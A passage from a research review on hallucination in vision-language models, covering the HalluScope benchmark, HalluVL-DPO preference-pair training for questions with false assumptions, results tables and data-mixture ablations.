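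If one language model plants all the errors in the pairs used by a test like LongHalQA, the model being tested could learn to spot the planted sentence by its style, without looking at the photograph. Using errors from several sources would make this harder.

### Questions that assume something false

*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) uses the most varied set of preference pairs in these studies. It examines questions that assume an absent object is present, such as "What colour is the mouse?" when there is no mouse. Its benchmark, HalluScope, includes questions about whether a present object, an unrelated absent object and a plausible absent object are in the image, followed by a question that assumes the plausible object is there. On images with COCO labels, Qwen2-VL-7B correctly denied 86.8% of the plausible objects when asked whether they were there,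 but it rejected the false assumption in only 59.3% of the questions that contained one.

Each prompt is a single sentence, so the task does not test long input. It combines discrimination and generation, because the model has to notice an error in the user's text but answers in its own words. The grader for these questions is given only the answer and the name of the object, so it could wrongly count a one-word answer such as "black" as a rejection.

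The researchers' training method, HalluVL-DPO, uses 20,000 pairs about computer-generated images:

| Kind of pair | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Questions that assume an absent object | 3,300 |
| Questions that assume a present object | 3,300 |
| Questions about a present object's details, with a wrong detail in the rejected answer | 3,300 |
| Yes-or-no questions about objects | 4,000 |
| Requests for a description | 6,000 |

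The model being trained writes most of the answers itself. The researchers add a correct hint about which objects are in the image to get the preferred answer and a false hint to get the rejected one. In the training pairs for Qwen2-VL-7B, giving a hint for only one of the two descriptions made the preferred ones about half as long as the rejected ones (95 tokens against 185). Training a model only on these descriptions shortened its captions by more than 70%. The researchers therefore added two other kinds of pairs. In one, both descriptions were written with hints, which evened out the lengths. In the other, the researchers replaced one sentence of a full description with a false one and let the model continue.

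The next table gives results for several methods on CP-Bench and two more familiar tests. All figures are percentages. CP-Bench has 750 questions with a false assumption and 750 with a true one. Antidote is an earlier method that Khayatan and colleagues rebuilt with their own settings.

| | False assumption rejected | True assumption accepted | POPE accuracy | COCO captions with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
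| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.5 | 100 | 87.6 | 53.0 |
| Sentinel | 1.8 | 100 | 86.8 | 9.0 |
| OPA-DPO | 16.6 | 92.6 | 84.3 | 10.2 |
| Antidote | 78.5 | 70.5 | 88.1 | 22.2 |
| HalluVL-DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | 86.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.2 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 37.8 |
| HalluVL-DPO | 63.4 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 23.4 |

Sentinel's sentence-level training on captions nearly eliminated caption errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the model still accepted almost every false assumption. The OPA-DPO paper shows examples of its model rejecting false assumptions, but in this test the model rejected only one in six. The two methods trained on preference pairs containing false assumptions rejected more than 70%. As with HDPO's misleading descriptions, training on errors in the prompt helped models handle them, while improvement on captions did not.

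After HalluVL-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B also wrongly rejected about a quarter of the true assumptions, up from none before. Its accuracy across true and false assumptions still rose from 50% to 73%, so it can distinguish them to some degree, unlike the DPO model in the sycophancy test, which rejected nearly every suggestion. But part of the gain may have come from making the model less likely to say that something is present, which would bring out what it had already learned. Its nearly unchanged POPE score is consistent with this explanation.

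The content of the preference pairs affects how well a model recognizes objects that are present. In a side experiment, Khayatan and colleagues compared 9,000 pairs whose answers differ in details with 9,000 pairs in which one answer mentions an object that the other doesn't. Recognition of present objects fell from 94.9% to 88.4% with the pairs about details, and to 74.7% with the pairs about objects. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the preferred answers in the second set, which denied an object more often.

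LLaVA-1.5-7B also lost some general ability. Its score on the perception part of MME, a set of short yes-or-no questions, fell from 1,493 to 1,360, and its score on the open-ended questions of MM-Vet fell from 38.0 to 34.5. On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test of school science, its accuracy fell from 65.5% to 62.7%. Qwen2-VL-7B was stable, and its ScienceQA accuracy rose slightly, from 81.1% to 82.2%. The researchers suggest that a stronger model writes better preference pairs for itself and is less easily disturbed by fine-tuning.

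Two comparisons keep the amount of data fixed. In one, Antidote and HalluVL-DPO each use 20,000 pairs, but Antidote's include 2,000 yes-or-no questions and no pairs about wrong details. Antidote did about as well as HalluVL-DPO on assumptions, with an overall accuracy of 75%, and slightly better on POPE. HalluVL-DPO had about half as many captions with errors and recognised more of HalluScope's plausible absent objects as absent (76.5% against 53.9%). HalluVL-DPO's broader mixture helped on some tests, though the methods for making the pairs also differed.

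In the other comparison, Khayatan and colleagues removed one kind of question pair at a time and added more of the others to keep the total at 20,000. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing diversity itself. Removing a kind of pair mainly hurt performance on tests with similar questions, but removing the pairs with a wrong detail lowered the results on every benchmark. The published chart scales each benchmark from the worst version to the best, so it shows the order of the results but not the size of the differences.

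The pairs with a wrong detail use the same questions as the pairs that assume a present object, but in their rejected answers another language model has changed something small, such as the colour of a light. Their wider benefit must therefore come from the kind of error rather than a new question format. For long texts, this suggests varying the errors inside the paragraphs as well as adding paragraphs to the prompts, because a LongHalQA description may name only objects that are present and still get a colour or position wrong.
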